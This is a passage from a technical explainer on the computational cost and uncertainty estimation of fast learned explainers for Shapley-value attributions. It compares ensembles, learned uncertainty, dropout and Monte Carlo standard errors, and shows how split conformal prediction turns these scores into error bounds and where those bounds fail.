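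This formula counts one pass of one fast explainer, but every member of the ensemble has to run on every input to produce the score. If there are 20 explainers and each takes as much computation as one model run, the average is 20 + 0.28 × 32, or about 29 runs per input, compared with 32 for recomputing every explanation. A limit of 10 runs would be impossible to meet at any coverage.

| Average model runs per explanation | Recomputation takes 32 runs, 72% coverage | Recomputation takes 1,201 runs, 80% coverage |
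|---|---|---|
| One explainer | 10 | 241 |
| 20 explainers as large as the explained model | 29 | 260 |
| 20 linear layers on shared embeddings | About 10 | About 241 |
| Recomputing everything | 32 | 1,201 |

When recomputing an explanation takes 32 runs, the ensemble is a bad use of computation. If its score has a correlation of 0.5 with error, recomputing the 28% of inputs it flags would catch a little over half of the worst fifth. With a single explainer and the same average of 29 runs per input, the user could recompute a random 87.5% of the explanations, including about 87.5% of the worst ones. When recomputation takes 1,201 runs, the ensemble is a much better use of computation, because its 19 extra passes per input are equivalent to recomputing less than 2% more of the inputs.

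The compute needed for each ensemble member depends on its design. The image explainers of Covert and colleagues each adapt a whole vision model, so running 20 of them could easily take as much compute as 20 model runs or more. A linear layer on BERT's embeddings needs only 768 multiplications per token, while BERT itself needs tens of millions. If the layers share one set of embeddings, running 20 of them adds almost no compute.

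An ensemble of linear layers takes little compute to train, but its members may not disagree much, because linear layers trained to completion on the same labels reach the same fit. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that this type of text explainer is stable against randomness in training even with 10% of the training data.

The formula also omits the computation needed to create the training labels. If 2,000 training inputs each need a 32-run Monte Carlo explanation, the labels take 64,000 runs. At 72% coverage, a single explainer saves 22 runs per input compared with recomputing everything, so it makes up for the label runs after about 2,900 explanations. The ensemble of 20 large explainers saves only three runs per input and needs about 21,000 explanations. The count starts again if the explained model changes. *OperatorSHAP* notes that few people outside industry need so many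 explanations of an unchanged model.

### Other scores

Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that training and running an ensemble can take too much compute to be practical. They offer learned uncertainty as a score that needs less compute, since it adds only one pass of a small network, but they call it "less grounded".

Dropout at test time needs only one trained explainer. Dropout stays on while the explainer runs 20 times on the same input, and the variance of its attributions serves as the uncertainty estimate. This saves 19 training runs compared with an ensemble of 20, but still takes 20 passes per input unless dropout is confined to the last few layers.

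Dropout variance and seed variance measure different things. Suppose a linear explainer gives a token an attribution of 0.3 through a single embedding coordinate, and dropout removes that coordinate 10% of the time. With the usual rescaling of the remaining coordinates, the variance is 0.3² × 0.1/0.9, or 0.01. This variance is the same whether the explainer learned the weight from ten tokens or ten thousand. Dropout variance can therefore be high for a large attribution that the explainer has learned well, and it doesn't reveal whether a weight is wrong.

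The samples used for a Monte Carlo explanation can also be used to estimate its standard errors, with almost no extra computation. With permutation sampling, the standard error is the standard deviation of a feature's effect across orderings divided by the square root of the number of orderings. In the two-word review, adding "not" lowers the output by 0.1 in one order and 0.8 in the other. The standard deviation is 0.35, so the standard error is about 0.10 with 12 orderings and 0.05 with 48.

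For KernelSHAP, *Improving KernelSHAP* shows how to estimate the uncertainty and detect when the values have converged. It also recommends pairing each sampled subset with its complement, which made the estimates converge faster in experiments.

A standard error can show that a recomputed explanation needs more samples, but it measures only sampling noise. It also requires some recomputation, so using it to choose which of 10,000 fast explanations to recompute would mean partly recomputing all of them.

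| Score | Extra computation for a new input | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed variance, 20 members | 19 explainer passes | Dependence on the training seed | Shared error |
| Learned uncertainty | One pass of a small network | Error patterns found in the training data, including shared ones | New kinds of error and biased labels |
| Dropout variance, 20 passes | About 19 explainer passes | Sensitivity to missing parts of the network | Wrong weights and shared error |
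| Monte Carlo standard error | Almost none after a recomputation | Sampling noise in the new explanation | Errors in the fast explanation and bias in the sampler |

Even a simple uncertainty score can make a fast explainer slower than the method it imitates. In *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023) trained fast explainers to imitate TreeSHAP, an efficient method for tree-based models. On the Adult dataset, TreeSHAP explained 2,442 people in 0.47 seconds, and a neural explainer took 0.14 seconds. Adding an uncertainty score based on each person's nearest neighbors increased the neural explainer's time to 20 seconds.

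Learned uncertainty is the better default for text, because it takes less compute than an ensemble of separate networks and correlated more strongly with error on both datasets. An ensemble makes more sense if running its members takes little compute compared with a recomputation, or if the user wants their average anyway. An ensemble may also be worth trying when learned uncertainty does badly, as on UCI-News.

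### Turning seed variance into an error bound

None of these scores directly gives the size of the error, but split conformal prediction can turn a score into a bound on it, using inputs whose target explanations are known. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure for any score meant to grow with uncertainty, including ensemble variance. The paper's version is for a single predicted value, but the procedure also works for the distance between two explanations.

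Let *u*(*x*) be the square root of the seed variance and *e*(*x*) the root mean squared error of the explanation that the user receives. For a 90% bound with 1,000 calibration inputs, the steps are:

1. Compute the target explanation for each calibration input, none of which the explainers trained on.
2. Calculate the ratio *e*(*x*)/*u*(*x*) for each one.
3. Sort the ratios and let *q* be the 901st smallest.
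4. For a new input, report *q* × *u*(*x*) as the upper bound on the error.

If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 ratios. The chance that it is among the 901 smallest is at least 901/1,001, so

$$\Pr\bigl[e(x) \le q\,u(x)\bigr] \ge 0.9$$

This argument doesn't assume that the explainers are accurate or that their disagreement follows a particular distribution. Using *q* also corrects the scale of seed variance. If changing the scale of the initial weights doubled every *u*(*x*) but left the errors unchanged, *q* would halve and the bounds would stay the same.

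However, calibration can't improve the ranking. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds even for a useless score, but the bounds are then useless too. If the explainers barely disagree, some ratios will be enormous, but adding a small constant to *u*(*x*) prevents this.

The target explanations take the most computation. At the rate that Monteiro Paes and colleagues report, 1,000 Yelp targets would take about five hours on an A100 GPU. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration inputs sufficient for most purposes, since the true coverage of a 90% bound is then typically between 88% and 92%. With 100 inputs, coverage would typically vary by roughly six percentage points either way. If the targets are noisy, the guarantee applies to the distance from the noisy targets.

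It isn't clear that seed variance would make the bounds more informative than using the same bound for every input. Alkhatib and colleagues calibrated 95% intervals for each feature's attribution on 30 datasets. They tried four ways of adjusting the width to the difficulty of the input, including the explained model's confidence and the distance to nearby training examples, but not ensemble disagreement. None made the intervals significantly narrower than using the same width for every input.

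The accuracy of the explainer mattered more. For the five most important features on Adult, the intervals covered on average 2.8% of the attribution range with tree-based explainers and 7.5% with a neural network.

Intervals for separate features give a weaker guarantee for the whole explanation. If ten intervals each have a 5% chance of missing the true value, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 50%. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024), in *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate a single interval for the similarity between the whole fast explanation and the true Shapley values. A user can then accept or reject the explanation as a whole. They tested this on 20 public datasets and report tight intervals.

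### Why the bound can fail for a particular input

The 90% guarantee applies on average across inputs. Suppose *q* is 4. Input A, on which the explainers agreed closely, gets a bound of 0.06, and input B gets a bound of 0.52. With the targets invented earlier, the first explainer's actual errors are 0.37 for A and 0.16 for B. The bound holds for B but fails for A because all the explainers make the same mistake on A. The guarantee still holds as long as the bound fails on no more than about one input in ten.

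The failures may also be concentrated among the explanations that users accept. Dividing by *u*(*x*) gives the tightest bounds to inputs with little disagreement, so errors that the explainers share are most likely to exceed the bound there. For example, if a user accepts the 800 of 1,000 explanations with the lowest disagreement, and the bound fails for 100 inputs that are all in that group, it fails for 12.5% of the accepted explanations and none of the flagged ones.

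People sometimes overlook this limitation. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites applied studies that describe conformal results as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) points out that in medicine, a method could reach 90% coverage by covering only the straightforward cases, which would make it useless where clinicians most need it.

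No calibration method can fully solve the problem. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, discuss why an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof for inputs that vary continuously. The correct answer could spike at a single input, and the calibration data would almost certainly not include that input. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input must allow for every possible spike, so its intervals have infinite average length.

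Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that calibrating each group separately gives the chosen coverage within every group. The groups could be types of business in a review dataset, or bands of seed variance with boundaries fixed beforehand. Calibrating only on explanations below the acceptance threshold would give a bound that holds for at least 90% of accepted explanations, on average over calibration sets. But each group needs its own target explanations, and coverage is less precise with a group of 200 than with a group of 1,000.

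If Alice's explanation is especially important, the lender can run its model on more altered versions of her application until the standard errors are small. This option, which ordinary prediction problems lack, measures her attributions directly, so the lender doesn't have to rely on how the explainer performed for other applicants.
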